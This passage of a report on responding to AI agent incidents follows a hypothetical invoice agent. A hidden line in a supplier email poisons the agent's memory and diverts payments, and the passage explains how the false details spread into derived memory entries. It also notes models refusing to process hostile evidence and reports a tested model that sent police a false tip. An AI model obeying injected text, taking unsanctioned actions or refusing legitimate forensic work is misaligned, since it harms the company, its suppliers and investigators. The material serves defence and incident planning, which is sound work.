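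Investigators who use AI to analyse evidence may also find that a cautious model refuses to process some of it, such as a hostile email. In a self-assessment, SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether they could switch to a system under their own control if their model provider refused to process evidence during an incident. A hostile email could also affect an AI system that reads it during the investigation, so that system should have no tools that can act on the email.

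### Recovering from the attack

For ordinary systems, recovery often means restoring a clean backup. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. Suppose the manufacturer backs up the agent's memory every night and keeps the last 30 copies. On 14 April the oldest copy dates from 15 March, almost two weeks after the agent stored the false account number, so all 30 copies contain it.

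The company therefore has to clean the memory itself. Searching for the account number will find the original entry, but the agent may have written others based on it, such as "this supplier changed banks in March, details confirmed". That entry doesn't contain the number, and it could lead the model to accept another false account later. If every entry has its source recorded, the company can delete everything that came from the hostile email. Otherwise it may have to erase the whole memory and lose useful notes, such as the one about the supplier that always splits its invoices. The agent may also have passed the false details to another agent or copied them into a report.

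Afterwards, the manufacturer should test a copy of the agent many times with the supplier's next invoice. Even 100 clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

Nelson and colleagues list recovery measures that include rebuilding systems, replacing files, installing patches and changing passwords. These repair the company's own technology but don't undo the effects an agent's actions may have elsewhere. The bank might be able to recall the payment of 13 April, but the earlier ones are probably gone. If the agent had also sent the supplier list to a stranger, nobody could recall it. Restoring the accounting database to 1 March would make matters worse, because it would delete the records of payments that had been made.

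Companies could plan for this by sorting an agent's actions according to how easily somebody can reverse them:

| Action | Can the manufacturer reverse it? | Sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's record | Yes, if the system keeps the old value | Keep a history of changes |
| Schedule a payment for Friday | Yes, until Friday | Delay payments to new accounts by a few days |
| Send a payment | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Approval beforehand |
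| Email a confidential file | No | Block unknown recipients |

A delay does little harm when invoices are due in 30 days, and it gives the clerk time to phone the supplier. But the supplier here noticed only after six weeks, so a delay would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the account.

### Telling other people

Nelson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of communication about an incident. The manufacturer would *coordinate* with its bank and the agent's vendor during the response. It would formally *notify* the supplier and anyone else a law or contract requires, perhaps including its insurer. It might have to make a *public* statement. And it could *share* the hidden line and the attacker's account number with other companies so they can look for the same attack.

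It should call the supplier on a number already on file, because the attacker may have sent the email from the supplier's own mailbox. In that case the supplier has an incident too, and other customers may have received the same email.

The legal duties vary by country and industry, and some are still changing. In the US, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 calls for covered organisations to report substantial incidents within 72 hours, but this requirement depends on detailed federal rules. In late September, Poireault (2026) reported that the rules were expected soon and that key details remained uncertain. A loss of 29,400 dollars probably wouldn't count as substantial, even if the rules covered this manufacturer.

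Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid account of what failed and when the company knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A lawyer might therefore advise the company to write as little as possible, while its security team needs the details. Nelson and colleagues recommend writing an after-action report with lessons learned and restricting access to incident records, but these measures don't remove the conflict.

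### What NIST plans to change

NIST knows that its guide needs work. According to NIST, IR 8621, the report on its May workshop, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The work it identifies for the future corresponds closely to the difficulties in accounts payable:

- updating SP 800-61 and other guidance on incident response
- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
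- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying how developers, deployers and users coordinate and who is responsible for what

NIST's announcement gives no date for the revised SP 800-61. At the workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still asking which real incidents should motivate new guidance. In the slides, Nelson describes three roles that AI can play in an incident. It can be the victim or target, deceive people on behalf of an attacker or a defender, and multiply what either side can do. The accounts-payable agent is a target in this scheme, though it also carries out the theft. Nelson adds that the current revision does not assume that defenders use AI.

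In its slides, NIST proposes dividing the subject into two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, and the other would cover the response to misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on national security and public safety. The hidden line in the supplier's email would belong to the first. If the agent had paid the wrong account without any attack, the case would belong to the second, although it has little to do with national security. Ordinary business losses from a malfunctioning agent could easily get little attention from either.

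Companies need guidance before this work is finished. According to the abstract of Saul's workshop talk (NIST, 2026), organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their response plans. Some other guidance exists. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) issued a document in March that covers types of AI incidents and a response plan. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) has published a summary on AI incident response, but states that the summary is not a list of best practices.

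### Attacks and uninstructed actions

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA distinguishes control incidents, where an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its information is the target. Injected text counts as an instruction, so the diverted payments are a cybersecurity incident.

This distinction is useful once the investigation is over, but on 14 April the manufacturer doesn't know which kind of incident it has. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as one example of what a control incident could involve, and the payment log looks the same in both cases. The company should therefore stop the payments and save the evidence first, and classify the incident after searching for hostile text.

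The guidance would help with some of this. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and refer to SP 800-61r3 throughout. The agencies recommend drills, a way to stop an agent quickly, and checks on containment before an agent resumes work. But they wrote it mainly for developers and evaluators. A manufacturer with one invoice agent has no control over the model's training and may have only one or two people to take part in a drill. The agencies also leave a system for scoring the severity of control incidents to future work.

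### Developer, vendor, manufacturer and supplier

After the attack, three companies could each blame another with some justification. The model's developer could say that its documentation warns about prompt injection. The agent's vendor could say that the manufacturer chose to allow payments to unverified accounts, and the manufacturer could say that the vendor's host passed invisible text to the model. The supplier, which may have done nothing wrong, would still be unpaid.

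No standard settles this dispute. NIST's agenda for the May workshop listed a panel on roles and responsibilities "in the era of AI Agents", and IR 8621 leaves the question to future work. Nelson and colleagues recommend a contract that clearly defines the provider's responsibilities, including how information flows and when the provider may act for its customer. They also say a provider may notice an attack before any single customer does, because it can compare events across all its customers. If the same hidden line reached 40 customers of the agent's vendor, the vendor might see the pattern within hours, but only if it is allowed to look at those customers' records. It would also need permission to warn the others.

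The manufacturer could settle several of these points before it buys the agent.

| Question for the contract | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| How long does the vendor keep prompts, memory entries and tool calls? | 180 days, and longer during an investigation |
| How soon must either side report a suspected attack? | Within 24 hours of first suspecting it |
| Who may stop the agent? | Either side, but the vendor must phone the manufacturer at once |
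| May the vendor warn its other customers? | Yes, without naming the manufacturer |
| Can the manufacturer test the model version involved? | Yes, for 90 days after the vendor replaces it |

The last answer may be the hardest to get, since the vendor often depends on a model developer that has made no such promise. A small manufacturer also has little power to change a large vendor's standard terms, but it can at least keep its own copies of the emails, approvals and payments.

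### Are victims neglected?

A contract can protect the manufacturer but not a company or public body that has no contract with anyone involved. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the October guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

One of the guidance's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes setting up channels through which they can report incidents. But the guidance is voluntary and addresses the organisation whose agent caused the problem, so a victim can't use it to demand logs, prompt notice or compensation. Much of the new federal effort also concerns reports to the government. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for AI developers to report incidents to federal officials. Slides from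 the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. They define incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body, and neither definition covers notifying the victim.

Parnes is therefore right about the gap, although a guide for developers was unlikely to fill it. Companies can prepare for being the victim themselves. The SANS self-assessment includes a question about whether a company's response plan covers a vendor's internal test that breaches the company's systems, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. Few ordinary plans would cover what to request. The company would need the vendor's records of what the agent read and did, because the company's own logs might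 show only a valid login.

In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of about two months. A strict deadline for notice after detection would have shortened the delay only slightly, because most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better monitoring would have helped, and so might a way for the police to trace the tip and ask about it. The manufacturer can provide this for its suppliers by having its agent identify itself in every message and include the phone number of someone in the finance department.
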